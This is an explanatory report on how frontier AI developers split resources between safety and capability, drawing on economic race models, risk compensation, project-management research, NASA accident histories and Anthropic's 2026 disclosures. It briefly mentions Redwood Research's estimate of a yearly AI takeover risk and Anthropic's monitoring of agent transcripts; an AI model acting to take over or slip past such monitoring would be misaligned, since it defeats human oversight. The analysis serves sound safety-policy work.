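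A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. If *r* is the price of compute, σ the chance that nobody causes a disaster and *d* the cost of a disaster to each developer, the payoff is

σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(X_s + X_p)

This formula shows how a company's safety share depends on its rivals. When θ is zero, a developer equalises the marginal returns on its two uses of compute by setting

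X_s/X_p = (α/β) × (own chance of causing a disaster) × (*q* + *d*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose that α equals β, *d* is 1 and the developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If it also has a 50% chance of winning, the ratio is 0.6, so 38% of its compute should go to safety. If it is far enough ahead to have a 90% chance of winning, the safety share should be 68%, because more performance would hardly improve its chances and it has more to lose from a disaster.

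The planner in this model cannot order developers to do safety work and can only change the price they pay for compute. If all developers are identical, raising that price makes the world safer only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both ½, so the threshold is 1, and a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is ½, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 91.5%. If θ is 2, the chance falls from 90% to 86.4%, because higher performance makes safety harder to achieve and the extra safety compute does not fully make up for it. A tax on compute would therefore reduce the risk of disaster when θ is 2 but increase it when θ is ½.

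The planner can also subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, the others can no longer compete, and the subsidised developer can be very safe. This assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If performance is valuable in itself, the developer may keep trying to increase it. Smaller subsidies can increase the danger, and when θ is high enough, the best policy is no subsidy.

If the two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better for the planner to subsidise the less cautious one. A subsidy to the cautious developer leads its rival to cut safety in order to keep up. Subsidising the less cautious developer relieves some of the pressure on it, and the cautious developer doesn't cut safety as much in response. Subsidising the more cautious developer does work if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival wrongly believes that safety is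 extremely easy.

Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of inputs, and they do not claim to have proved them. In the model, developers also cannot enter or leave the race, and they make all their decisions at once.

### When companies can watch each other

Over several years, companies can respond to what their rivals do. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) with two firms whose research adds to a shared risk of disaster. Another of Gan's papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), reports their finding that firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high.

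They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but they model a race with a single decision, where knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, each also needs to see whether the other is keeping its side of a bargain. AI companies are closer to this second situation, though they often keep their strongest models private for some time.

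Laboratory games provide some evidence on how people respond to competition. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one version, in which two companies choose a safe or an unsafe step in each round. A safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe steps raise the chance that it loses everything it has earned. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round strongly predicted that a player would choose an unsafe step, and predicted it much better than the level of risk did. These players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a risk to everyone.

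### Risk compensation

If safety work became cheaper, a company could get more protection for the same money, or it could build something more dangerous and keep the risk at the same level. Economists call the second response risk compensation. The classic example is a 1975 claim that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which developers trade safety against performance. A breakthrough in alignment makes every level of performance safer, but each company can then build a stronger, riskier system to beat its rivals, and this competition can cancel the whole benefit. Total risk could even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

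A safety breakthrough still helps if companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach, because they have no room to take more risk. It therefore helps most reliably among companies that care little about safety. Among moderately careful companies, small safety improvements may achieve nothing, but very large ones still help.

Risk compensation can occur without competition, though competition makes it worse. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a model with one lab. Outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and the lab then chooses a capability level C. Everyone survives with probability e^(−C/S), and survival is worth C + *k* to the lab, where *k* is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing C = S − *k*, or no AI if S is below *k*.

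With *k* at 1, the effect of more safety work depends on whether something else limits capability:

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Without a limit, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The lab still gains by its own standards, because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety. With a limit, the chance of survival falls at first and then recovers. Aircraft followed a similar path. Few people would fly in planes that crashed as often as the first prototypes, so the earliest safety improvements led to more crashes because more people flew. Later improvements made flying very safe.

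The essay gives two conditions for safety work to backfire in this way. People at the lab must prefer life without the system to a catastrophe, and safety concerns must be holding the lab far below the capability it would otherwise choose. The exact size of the effect depends on the formula for survival. In practice, risk compensation is probably partial, and the lab needs time to build the more capable system, so the risk is lower in the meantime.

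A reader of the essay replied that AI companies show little restraint of this kind. If they are already going almost as fast as they can, they cannot go much faster when safety improves, so safety work simply reduces the risk. The reader added that much safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company presses ahead. The essay's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this could well change as systems became more dangerous.

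If a capability threshold makes a company hold a model back until it has adequate safeguards, a cheaper safeguard brings the release forward. Customers get the benefits sooner, but the risk at release may be no lower than before. A government that wanted the safety work to lower the risk could also cap capability. Without a cap, it would do better to fund work that protects systems companies will release anyway than work that makes a much stronger system acceptable to release.

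Safety work done outside a lab can also lead the lab to do less of its own, which the essay treats as a separate problem. A lab that receives a free alignment method from a university might move some of its safety researchers to capability work. The share of its resources that goes to safety would fall, though its systems could still be safer than before.

### What a safety budget buys

The race models treat each company as a single decision-maker, but inside a company, people who want more safety often have to bargain with others who care more about products or speed. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Usefulness can mean revenue, speed or anything else the developer wants. Someone who wants more safety can look for measures that provide more of it for the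 same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness.

This model works well for a developer that shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but has to hurry because of a competitor. The developer will choose the measures that reduce risk the most for the resources they use. Making it more capable can increase its safety budget, because further progress becomes less valuable to it. Rich societies in Jones's model spend more on safety for a similar reason. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weak for AI developers, because capability advances spread to competitors.

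The model also applies to some developers that care less about safety. For example, valuable employees could threaten to quit unless the company makes changes up to a certain total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick the ones they think remove the most risk for that cost. They also know the company well enough to make sensible requests and to notice if it breaks its promises.

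The link between cost and safety is much weaker when a company acts to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will spend 10 units on the measures below and that their risk reductions add up.

| Measure | Cost | Risk removed (percentage points) | Approval from critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internal access | 4 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Longer testing before release | 6 | 2.4 | 3 |
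| Public safety report | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Strict content filter | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

A company that wants to reduce risk chooses the access limits and the longer testing, which together remove 4.4 points. One that wants to please its critics chooses the filter and the report, which together remove only 1 point. Both companies have a safety budget of 10 units, so an outsider who compared only their safety shares would see no difference. If the second company raises its budget to 14 units, it adds the access limits but still removes only 3 points.

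The critics may be reasonable. Outside assessors have to focus on risks they can explain to their audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, prefer ones inspectors can check, and face lobbying from the companies. Employees may complain about whatever they happen to notice.

A law could set a maximum yearly risk and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it, rather than prescribe specific measures. Redwood doubts that this will happen. It expects companies to impose around a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and a government that shared this expectation would probably do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company did claim to meet a legal limit, Redwood would suspect that its risk assessment was wrong.

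For these situations, Redwood suggests judging a measure by how much risk it removes and how hard it would be to get the company to adopt it. That difficulty depends partly on the measure's cost to the company, whether outsiders can understand it, who supports it and whether anyone can check it. In the invented example, the limits on internal access remove the most risk per unit of cost but get the least approval, so employees may have to push for them.

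## Surveys and case histories from other organisations with many projects

Manufacturers and space agencies divided staff and money among several projects long before AI companies existed. AI companies can learn from their experience how such divisions tend to go wrong, but not how much to spend on safety. When a current project gets into trouble, managers often take staff and money from work that would have helped later projects.

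### How companies choose their projects

For *New product portfolio management* (1999), Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt surveyed 205 American companies about how they choose which products to develop. They also interviewed managers at leading firms to find out which methods existed. The most popular were financial methods, which rank projects by a measure such as expected profit. *Portfolio management for new product development* (2001), a later article by the same researchers, puts strategic methods second. Bubble diagrams, which plot projects on a chart (for example, risk against reward), came third. Scoring models, in which managers rate each project against a list of criteria, came fourth.

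In one strategic method, senior managers first divide the budget into "buckets" for different types of work, and projects then compete only within their own bucket. A safety budget that a company sets in advance is one such bucket. Suppose a dollar spent on a coding agent brings in $3, a dollar spent on a chatbot brings in $2, and a dollar spent on a shared alignment method brings in 50 cents. A company that ranks projects by revenue will give the alignment method nothing. If it puts 10% of its budget in a safety bucket, the alignment method competes only with other safety work for that money.

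In the survey, companies that relied on financial methods had worse portfolios, and those with the best portfolios tended to use strategic methods and scoring models. The researchers sorted the businesses into four groups according to how managers viewed portfolio management. The best-performing group, the "Benchmark businesses", put less weight on financial methods and more on strategic ones, tended to combine several methods, and applied clear rules to every project.

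This does not show that strategic methods caused the better results. A company with plenty of money can afford formal procedures and a long-term strategy, while a struggling one may rank projects by profit because it needs cash soon. Managers who think well of their procedures may also rate their projects highly. The best businesses also combined methods, so it is hard to tell which methods helped. A better test would follow companies before and after they adopted buckets, alongside similar companies that did not.

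Later writers have also been cautious. *An Empirical Investigation of the Antecedents and Outcomes of NPD Portfolio Success* (2014) calls this research descriptive and notes that it did not establish a link to market performance. *Making Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) considers it almost impossible to work out how much of a company's realised value came from portfolio management. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since their firm publishes Stage-Gate's *Portfolio Management*, a guide recommending approaches to businesses.

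The survey measured commercial success, such as whether projects were valuable and fit the company's strategy, so it gives no direct evidence that a safety bucket prevents harm. Its most useful finding for AI companies may be that many businesses struggle to choose projects and divide resources between them. They still did decades later, when *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (Cooper and Sommer, 2023) reported that firms rated their own project selection and resource allocation at 4 out of 10.

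### How trouble spreads from one project to the next

Even a company that chooses its projects well can have trouble carrying them out. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) simulated a company that launches one product a year. Each product takes two years, so two are always in development. Engineers spend the first year on early work, such as finding out what customers want, and the second on design and testing. The same engineers do both jobs, and when time is short, the product closer to launch gets priority.

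Suppose product A, due this year, turns out to have serious flaws. Managers move engineers to it from product B, due next year. A launches on time, but the engineers have skipped part of the early work on B, so B has more flaws than usual when its design begins. Fixing those takes engineers away from product C. The trouble can continue for years, even if nothing else goes wrong. Repenning calls the unplanned use of staff to fix late problems "fire fighting".

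The simulated company has 180 early tasks and 1,500 design tasks a year, and enough staff for 3,600 tasks. Each design task has a 19% chance of failing and needing another attempt if the company has done all the early work on the product, and a 75% chance if it has done none. A task that fails with probability *p* takes 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, so the design takes about 1,850 attempts with the early work and 6,000 without it. Skipping the 180 early tasks can therefore add more than 4,000 design attempts, bringing the total well above what the staff can handle.

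Repenning then increased the workload for a single year. After a 20% increase, the company did less early work for a while and then recovered. After a 25% increase, it never recovered, even though the workload had returned to normal. It settled into doing little early work and launching worse products.

The company had crossed a tipping point. In a simplified version of the model, the only thing that carries over from one year to the next is *f*, the fraction of early work the company completed. If K is the number of tasks it can do in a year, C the number of early tasks and D the number of design tasks, then

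*f* this year = (K − D/(1 − *p*)) / C

or the nearest limit if the result is below 0 or above 1. The chance of failure, *p*, is higher if last year's *f* was low. In Repenning's illustration, a company that completes 60% of its early work one year completes about 70% the next year and almost 95% the year after. A company that completes 40% manages only about 25% the next year and then even less. *Past the Tipping Point*, a companion article, compares this to the number of infections above which a disease becomes an epidemic.

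### Moving safety staff to the most urgent model

The same formula can describe a safety team at an AI company. In an invented example, the team has 1,000 staff-months a year and always works on two models, one close to release and one for the following year. The model close to release needs 600 fixes, and each attempt at a fix takes one staff-month. Early work on a model, such as developing tests and studying the training data, takes 200 staff-months. An attempt at a fix fails 20% of the time if the team has done all the early work on that model and 50% of the time if it has done none.

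In a normal year, the team spends 600/0.8 = 750 staff-months on fixes and 200 on early work, which leaves 50 to spare. Then one model needs extra work just before its release, and the company moves people to it from the next model.

| Year | Early work completed after 120 extra staff-months | Early work completed after 135 extra staff-months |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the extra work | 65% | 58% |
| One year later | 68% | 54% |
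| Two years later | 74% | 47% |
| Three years later | 85% | 31% |
| Four years later | 100% | 0% |

The tipping point is at 61% of early work. A team that falls below it eventually does no early work and completes only 500 of the 600 fixes each model needs, although everyone works as hard as before.

Recovering from the decline is harder than preventing it. To get above 61% again within a year, the team would need about 323 extra staff-months, more than twice the unexpected work that caused the decline. Alternatively, the company could release a simpler model that needs 27% fewer fixes.

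The three-project example in the section on portfolio theory favored putting safety staff wherever they remove the most hazard this year. Repenning's model also accounts for the extra hazard that moving them creates in next year's AI model. Counting that hazard might still favor moving staff to the urgent AI model, but it would favor moving fewer of them or returning them sooner.

The company could instead reserve 200 staff-months for early work, whatever happens. After the larger surprise, it would be 85 staff-months short on the urgent model and would have to delay the release by five or six weeks. It could make up the lost work from its spare time over the following two years. The reserve is a strategic bucket within the safety budget, and it works only if the company is willing to accept the delay.

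A little spare capacity helps a lot. With 950 staff-months, exactly enough for the planned work, any surprise starts the decline. With 1,000, the team can absorb a surprise of about 127 staff-months, and with 1,050, about 222. Repenning therefore recommends keeping some slack, and stopping doubtful projects early instead of hoping they will catch up. However, to be certain of recovering from any surprise, a company would need enough staff to do all the fixes without any early work, which is 1,200 staff-months here. It would then have given up the savings that make early work worthwhile.

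A company can also cause this problem by becoming more cautious. Suppose it raises its release standard from 600 fixes per model to 660 without hiring anyone. Even with all the early work done, it now needs 825 + 200 = 1,025 staff-months. The fraction of early work it completes falls to 88% in the first year, 67% in the second, 30% in the third and zero in the fourth. By the fourth year, it completes fewer fixes per model than it did under the old standard. To avoid this, it needs to hire before it raises the standard, or release fewer models.

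### How far to trust the simulation

Repenning chose the inputs to his simulation, so the 20% and 25% are not estimates for real companies. His assumptions have more support. Field studies of manufacturers found that managers neglected early work to meet launch dates, and one project manager said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch". Black and Repenning's *Why Firefighting Is Never Enough* built a related model from data from a company worried about its product quality. Taylor and Ford (2006) found similar tipping points within single projects.

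Managers may not learn from experience to avoid the problem. They quickly see the benefit of moving engineers to a late project, but the harm appears a year later in a different one. Repenning expects them to blame the engineers, who do seem to be neglecting their early work, and to respond with more reporting requirements or higher targets. Both responses leave the engineers with less spare time.

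The loop depends on early work saving more effort than it takes. This is reasonable to assume for finding out what customers want, but less certain for safety research, given Toby Ord's argument about nearsightedness. If early safety work on next year's model is mostly wasted, the company loses little by moving those researchers to the urgent model.

Unlike the simulated company, an AI company can postpone a launch, though it risks losing ground to competitors. A delay breaks the loop only if the staff already on the late model use the extra time to finish it while other people continue their early work.

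The model is too optimistic about safety staff because it assumes that engineers can switch between projects without losing any time. Real specialists lose time when they switch, so a company loses more early work for each fix it gains than the model predicts. Compute is easier to move, but early experiments still don't happen if their chips are moved to another project.

### NASA's faster, better, cheaper missions

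In 1992 Daniel Goldin, then head of NASA, began replacing a few large, expensive missions with many smaller ones. He called this approach "faster, better, cheaper", and one reason for it was that NASA would depend less on any single mission. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which landed in 1997, was an early success.

After several failures by 1999, Goldin asked Tony Spear, who had managed Pathfinder, to review the approach. Spear (2000), in *NASA FBC Task Final Report*, concluded from interviews and workshops that the failure rate was too high. He named six early missions, including Pathfinder and the lunar probe Clementine, whose goals had fitted their budgets and schedules fairly well. For some later missions, NASA set tighter cost limits while adding requirements and changing the funding during the projects. NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter because of a simple mathematical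 error, which a second review blamed on poor communication and teamwork (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

Spear attributed most of the decade's failures to poor communication and to mistakes in engineering and management, rather than to new technology or the dangers of space. Having more missions made such mistakes more likely, because NASA needed more project managers and review teams while experienced people were retiring or leaving for industry. Some of the new managers had not spent years working their way up before running a mission, as earlier managers had. Senior managers also had less time for each mission.

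This weakens the argument that spreading work across many small projects reduces risk. Ten small missions are safer than one large one only if they do not all depend on the same overstretched managers. An AI company that goes from five products to ten without training more safety reviewers has the same problem, even if each new product is less dangerous than the earlier ones.

Spear proposed two ways of setting a budget. The people on a project could estimate its cost themselves, or headquarters could fix the budget and let them reduce the mission's goals to fit, as it had with Pathfinder. For an AI company, the second approach would mean limiting what a model may do, or how many people may use it, when the safety budget is too small for the full release. Spear also warned NASA against giving up basic research for the sake of the next few missions. Shared safety work faces the same pressure,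 because it seldom helps the next model due for release.

Spear was not a neutral judge, because he had managed one of the approach's best-known successes and the official who introduced it had commissioned the review. None of the hundreds of people he interviewed wanted to go back to the old way, but many worked in the program. It also helps explain their support that these missions were robotic. When one failed, NASA lost money and scientific results, and other missions could partly make up for that. Goldin had told staff it was "OK to fail" at bold projects, which is sensible advice for a Mars probe but not for a crewed vehicle.

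### The Space Shuttle's budget and schedule

NASA was also flying the Space Shuttle during this period. In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck its left wing, but the investigators blamed management practices equally. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Shuttle program had lost 40% of its purchasing power over about a decade, and NASA had repeatedly used the program's money to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station. NASA had also cut the program's workforce and outsourced some of its work, including safety oversight.

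The Shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of *Columbia*, compared with 24 before the *Challenger* accident of 1986. The Space Station depended on it for parts and crew, so any delay to the Shuttle delayed the Station. Before the *Columbia* accident, managers were under intense pressure to deliver a particular piece of the Station by a fixed date.

NASA had therefore taken money from one project to rescue another, while making the rescued project depend on the one it had cut. Repenning's engineers did something similar when they neglected next year's product, though the project NASA neglected was already in operation.

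NASA also put off upgrades that would have made the Shuttle safer, because NASA, Congress and the White House did not know how long it would keep flying. An AI company might likewise hesitate to build better safeguards for a model it expects to replace in six months, and then keep the model in service for two years.

The 40% refers to the Shuttle program's whole budget, so it does not show how the share spent on safety changed. That share could have risen if NASA had cut everything else faster. The figure also does not show how much riskier the cuts made each flight. NASA lost the first Shuttle on the program's 25th flight and the second 88 flights later, which is a smaller fraction of flights in the later period, but two accidents are too few to show whether the Shuttle had become safer or more dangerous.

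Long periods without an accident can also mislead managers. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. But even if every flight had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would be about one in six. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe has even less evidence that its safety budget is large enough.

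Investigators usually study organisations that have had an accident, so they learn less about those that made similar cuts and were lucky, or that overspent on safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also knew the outcome when it judged NASA's decisions. Its case is stronger because the commission that investigated *Challenger* had found many of the same problems, including schedule pressure, a weak safety organisation and managers who got used to warning signs.

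After the *Challenger* accident, NASA took 32 months to return the Shuttle to flight, and the recovery cost the country about $12 billion. The commission that investigated the accident recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at each space flight center continued to report to the center's director. By 2003 several of the old practices had returned.

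After the *Columbia* accident, the investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte in FlightGlobal as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". NASA says its safety panel's 2025 report still named budgets, workforce and technical authority among the connected causes of the agency's biggest challenges.

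### Which lessons carry over to AI developers

AI developers resemble these organisations in that their projects overlap and compete for a few experienced people, release dates put pressure on anyone who might find a reason to delay, and most warning signs turn out to be harmless. To find out whether safety work is under pressure, one could ask how often safety staff leave early research to help with a release, and whether they come back. A safety share would not show this, because they count as safety staff in both jobs.

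NASA's money problems are less relevant to the leading AI companies, which have been growing quickly, while NASA's human spaceflight program could not get budget increases through the 1990s. Growth can provide the slack Repenning recommends, but only if companies do not use all of it to start more projects. Companies can also buy equipment faster than they can train experienced safety staff, so growth may still lead to the shortage of experience Spear described.

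NASA could also do little to repair a spacecraft on its way to Mars. An AI company can usually fix or withdraw a model after release unless it has published the weights, so it has a better case for releasing one with minor flaws.

AI products also often share an underlying model. In Repenning's simulation, next year's product suffers because engineers skipped work on it, but this year's flaws do not pass directly into its design. If an AI company builds its next model from the current one, or uses the current one to generate training data, the flaws may carry over. Fixing the current model could then serve as early work on the next, so moving safety staff to the urgent model would do less harm to the next one. This depends on the fix, since a better training method would help both models, but a filter that blocks one kind of bad answer might need replacing within a year.

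## What AI companies disclose and what outsiders have counted

The *Columbia* investigators could calculate how much purchasing power the Shuttle program had lost in a decade, but outsiders cannot yet do anything similar for safety work at AI companies. They have two main figures. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, and a business intelligence firm, searching public profiles, found that about 3% of the staff at four companies worked on safety. The two percentages have different denominators, and neither shows which projects the safety work protects.

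### One week of compute at Anthropic

The 6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a report dated 17 September 2026. The figure covers the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, evaluation and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work.

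The safety share depends on how Anthropic classifies research that helps with both safety and capability. If such research used another 10% of research compute and Anthropic counted none of it as safety, counting all of it would raise the share from 6% to 16%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, so the company may have left out some work that others would count.

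Sorting projects also takes judgment. If a project uses 2% of research compute, one person might count it as safety work and another as capability research. Outsiders can't check these decisions yet, but Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like this one.

One week is also a small sample. A large training run that week would have lowered the safety share without anyone cutting safety work, and a round of testing before a release would have raised it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the same month, so the share could have been unusually high or low. The company intends to publish its measurements regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which would show how much the share varies. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if AI developers agree to slow down together.

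### How press accounts misread the figures

Ghaffary left out the word "research", so readers could easily take the 6% for a share of all compute. Six percent of Anthropic's whole compute bill for the first half of 2026 is $540 million. But the part that went to training, research and internal use is estimated to be at least $5.93 billion, and 6% of that is about $360 million, or 4% of the whole bill. Even the lower figure is rough, because internal use includes things other than AI research, the sample week fell after the half-year ended, and a share of chip time can differ from a share of spending.

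Ghaffary also described the compute as going to "safety monitoring", which is much narrower than Infobae's list. Monitoring means watching what AI agents do and doesn't include alignment research, which is meant to change their goals.

The report's other safety figure, 12%, caused more confusion. Business Today and Mint describe it as safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research, the part of research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. Business Today and Mint are probably right, because Ghaffary gave a range of 6% to 12% "depending on the type of research being done", which only makes sense if both numbers are safety shares.

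If both percentages are right, AI-driven work cannot have used much more than half of research compute, because safety's 12% share of that work would then exceed 6% of the total. If AI-driven work used 30%, safety's share of the remaining research compute was about 3.4%.

Large training runs may account for much of the compute used in research that is not AI-driven, which would lower safety's share there no matter how many safety experiments people ran. Safety's higher share in AI-driven research therefore does not mean that AI systems give safety a higher priority than human researchers do.

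### Compute spending in the prospectus

Anthropic's S-1, the stock-market prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, covers spending on all of its compute, which the company runs as one shared pool. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to compare two half-years. The last row below is hypothetical and applies the 6% from July to both half-years.

| Compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
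|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Safety, if it took 6% of the row above | $0.07 billion | $0.36 billion |

In this hypothetical case, safety compute grows fivefold in a year, and its share of all compute rises from 3.1% to 4.0%. The share rises because research compute grows faster than the compute used to serve users. A company could truthfully advertise either increase, even though nobody decided to give safety a higher priority.

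The prospectus gives little information about the share of spending that goes to safety. Tom's Hardware identifies three main costs: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development with the researchers' other work, and filters that check customers' requests may fall partly under the cost of serving them.

Anthropic also wrote the prospectus for investors, and Zvi thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to look like a normal business. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. A single special share, which the founders control, will carry 50.1%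 of the votes on ordinary matters, so new shareholders will have little power to demand a breakdown of how the company divides its resources.

### Commitments made years ahead

Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and some of its contracts run for a decade. These are four of the largest that Tom's Hardware lists:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
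|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2026 to 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary because they count different things. In September, Reuters reported a figure of at least $518 billion from an earlier, confidential prospectus. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes contracts that Anthropic can leave. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the larger figure as a fixed liability. Anthropic left the total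 blank in its October filing.

The contracts set how much Anthropic will pay but not how it will use the chips. If demand ever fell short, the company would have spare chips that it had to pay for anyway, and lending them to safety researchers would cost it very little.

In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are averages over all compute, including research, so they don't measure the value of an additional chip, but they suggest that setting chips aside for safety now means giving up more revenue.

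### A count of safety staff

None of the leading companies publishes how many people work on safety. For a column that Mint carried in March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for the number. When they declined, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate it. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Of these, 119 worked at Anthropic.

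The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for finding flaws). Some of these people can hardly be called full-time safety staff. But the search would also miss employees who don't mention safety in public, and those who work on secret projects or security have good reasons not to mention it.

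OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety work is part of all its key teams. xAI did not respond.

The companies may well be right that Glass.ai missed people, but even if it found only half of the safety staff, the true share would be only about 7%. For the share to reach 10%, Glass.ai would have to have missed two thirds of them. Counting only technical employees could raise the share as much, because the 11,000 includes people in sales, law and administration. If only half of the employees were technical, the 373 would be nearly 7% of technical staff.

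Combining the count with later figures is also risky. Dividing Anthropic's 119 by its 5,300 employees at the end of September gives 2.2%, but Anthropic was probably smaller in March and has presumably hired more safety staff since.

### The other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published measurements of how much of their compute, staff or spending goes to safety. OpenAI promised compute to its Superalignment team in 2023, but that was a plan for future use. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish figures like its own but admits that the industry has no standard method for producing them.

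Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute, which includes any compute used for safety work and so gives them a denominator for calculating safety's share. Epoch AI's explorer covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (also called xAI). It counts the chips that a developer uses for research and for running its models, whether owned or rented, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

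Even when the share of compute spent on safety is unknown, a company's total gives a sense of scale. If half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalent chips in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI were used for research, each percentage point of research compute would equal about 8,500 chips. A safety team with 2% of that compute would have about 17,000, more than most university researchers could hope for, even though its percentage share would make it look neglected.

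### What compute, staff and money leave out

Compute is a poor measure of safety work that depends on people thinking carefully, as Anthropic notes about its own figures. According to Mint, Anthropic's system for reviewing agents' past activity flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and sends about 50 of the most important cases to human reviewers. Reading 50 transcripts takes almost no compute, but those reviewers may be the only people who see a serious problem.

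A headcount includes those reviewers but gives every employee equal weight, however productive they are. The column that published the Glass.ai count mentions that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the protein-folding work that won a Nobel Prize. The columnist was complaining that companies get a lot of good publicity from small humanitarian teams, but the example also shows that 0.3% of a company's staff can produce one of its most important results. A headcount also doesn't show whether safety staff have enough chips, or whether anyone listens when they object to a release.

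Spending puts people and chips on a single scale, but it leaves out revenue that a company gives up. Zvi cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion for Anthropic, or $5.6 billion a month. If delaying a launch for safety reasons lowered that revenue by 5% for a month, the company would lose $280 million, not far below the $360 million estimated above for six months of safety compute. Spending also rises when chips or researchers become more expensive, even if the company gets no more safety work done.

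All three are inputs, so a company could increase every one of them and still have less protection if its systems became dangerous faster.

### Better measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research. Some are familiar, such as the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips rather than to people. They think companies could track these fairly easily and outsiders could start estimating headcount and compute from public sources.

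They also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Companies could test AI systems on both kinds of research task and survey their staff. Randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI are another option, but they would take much more effort.

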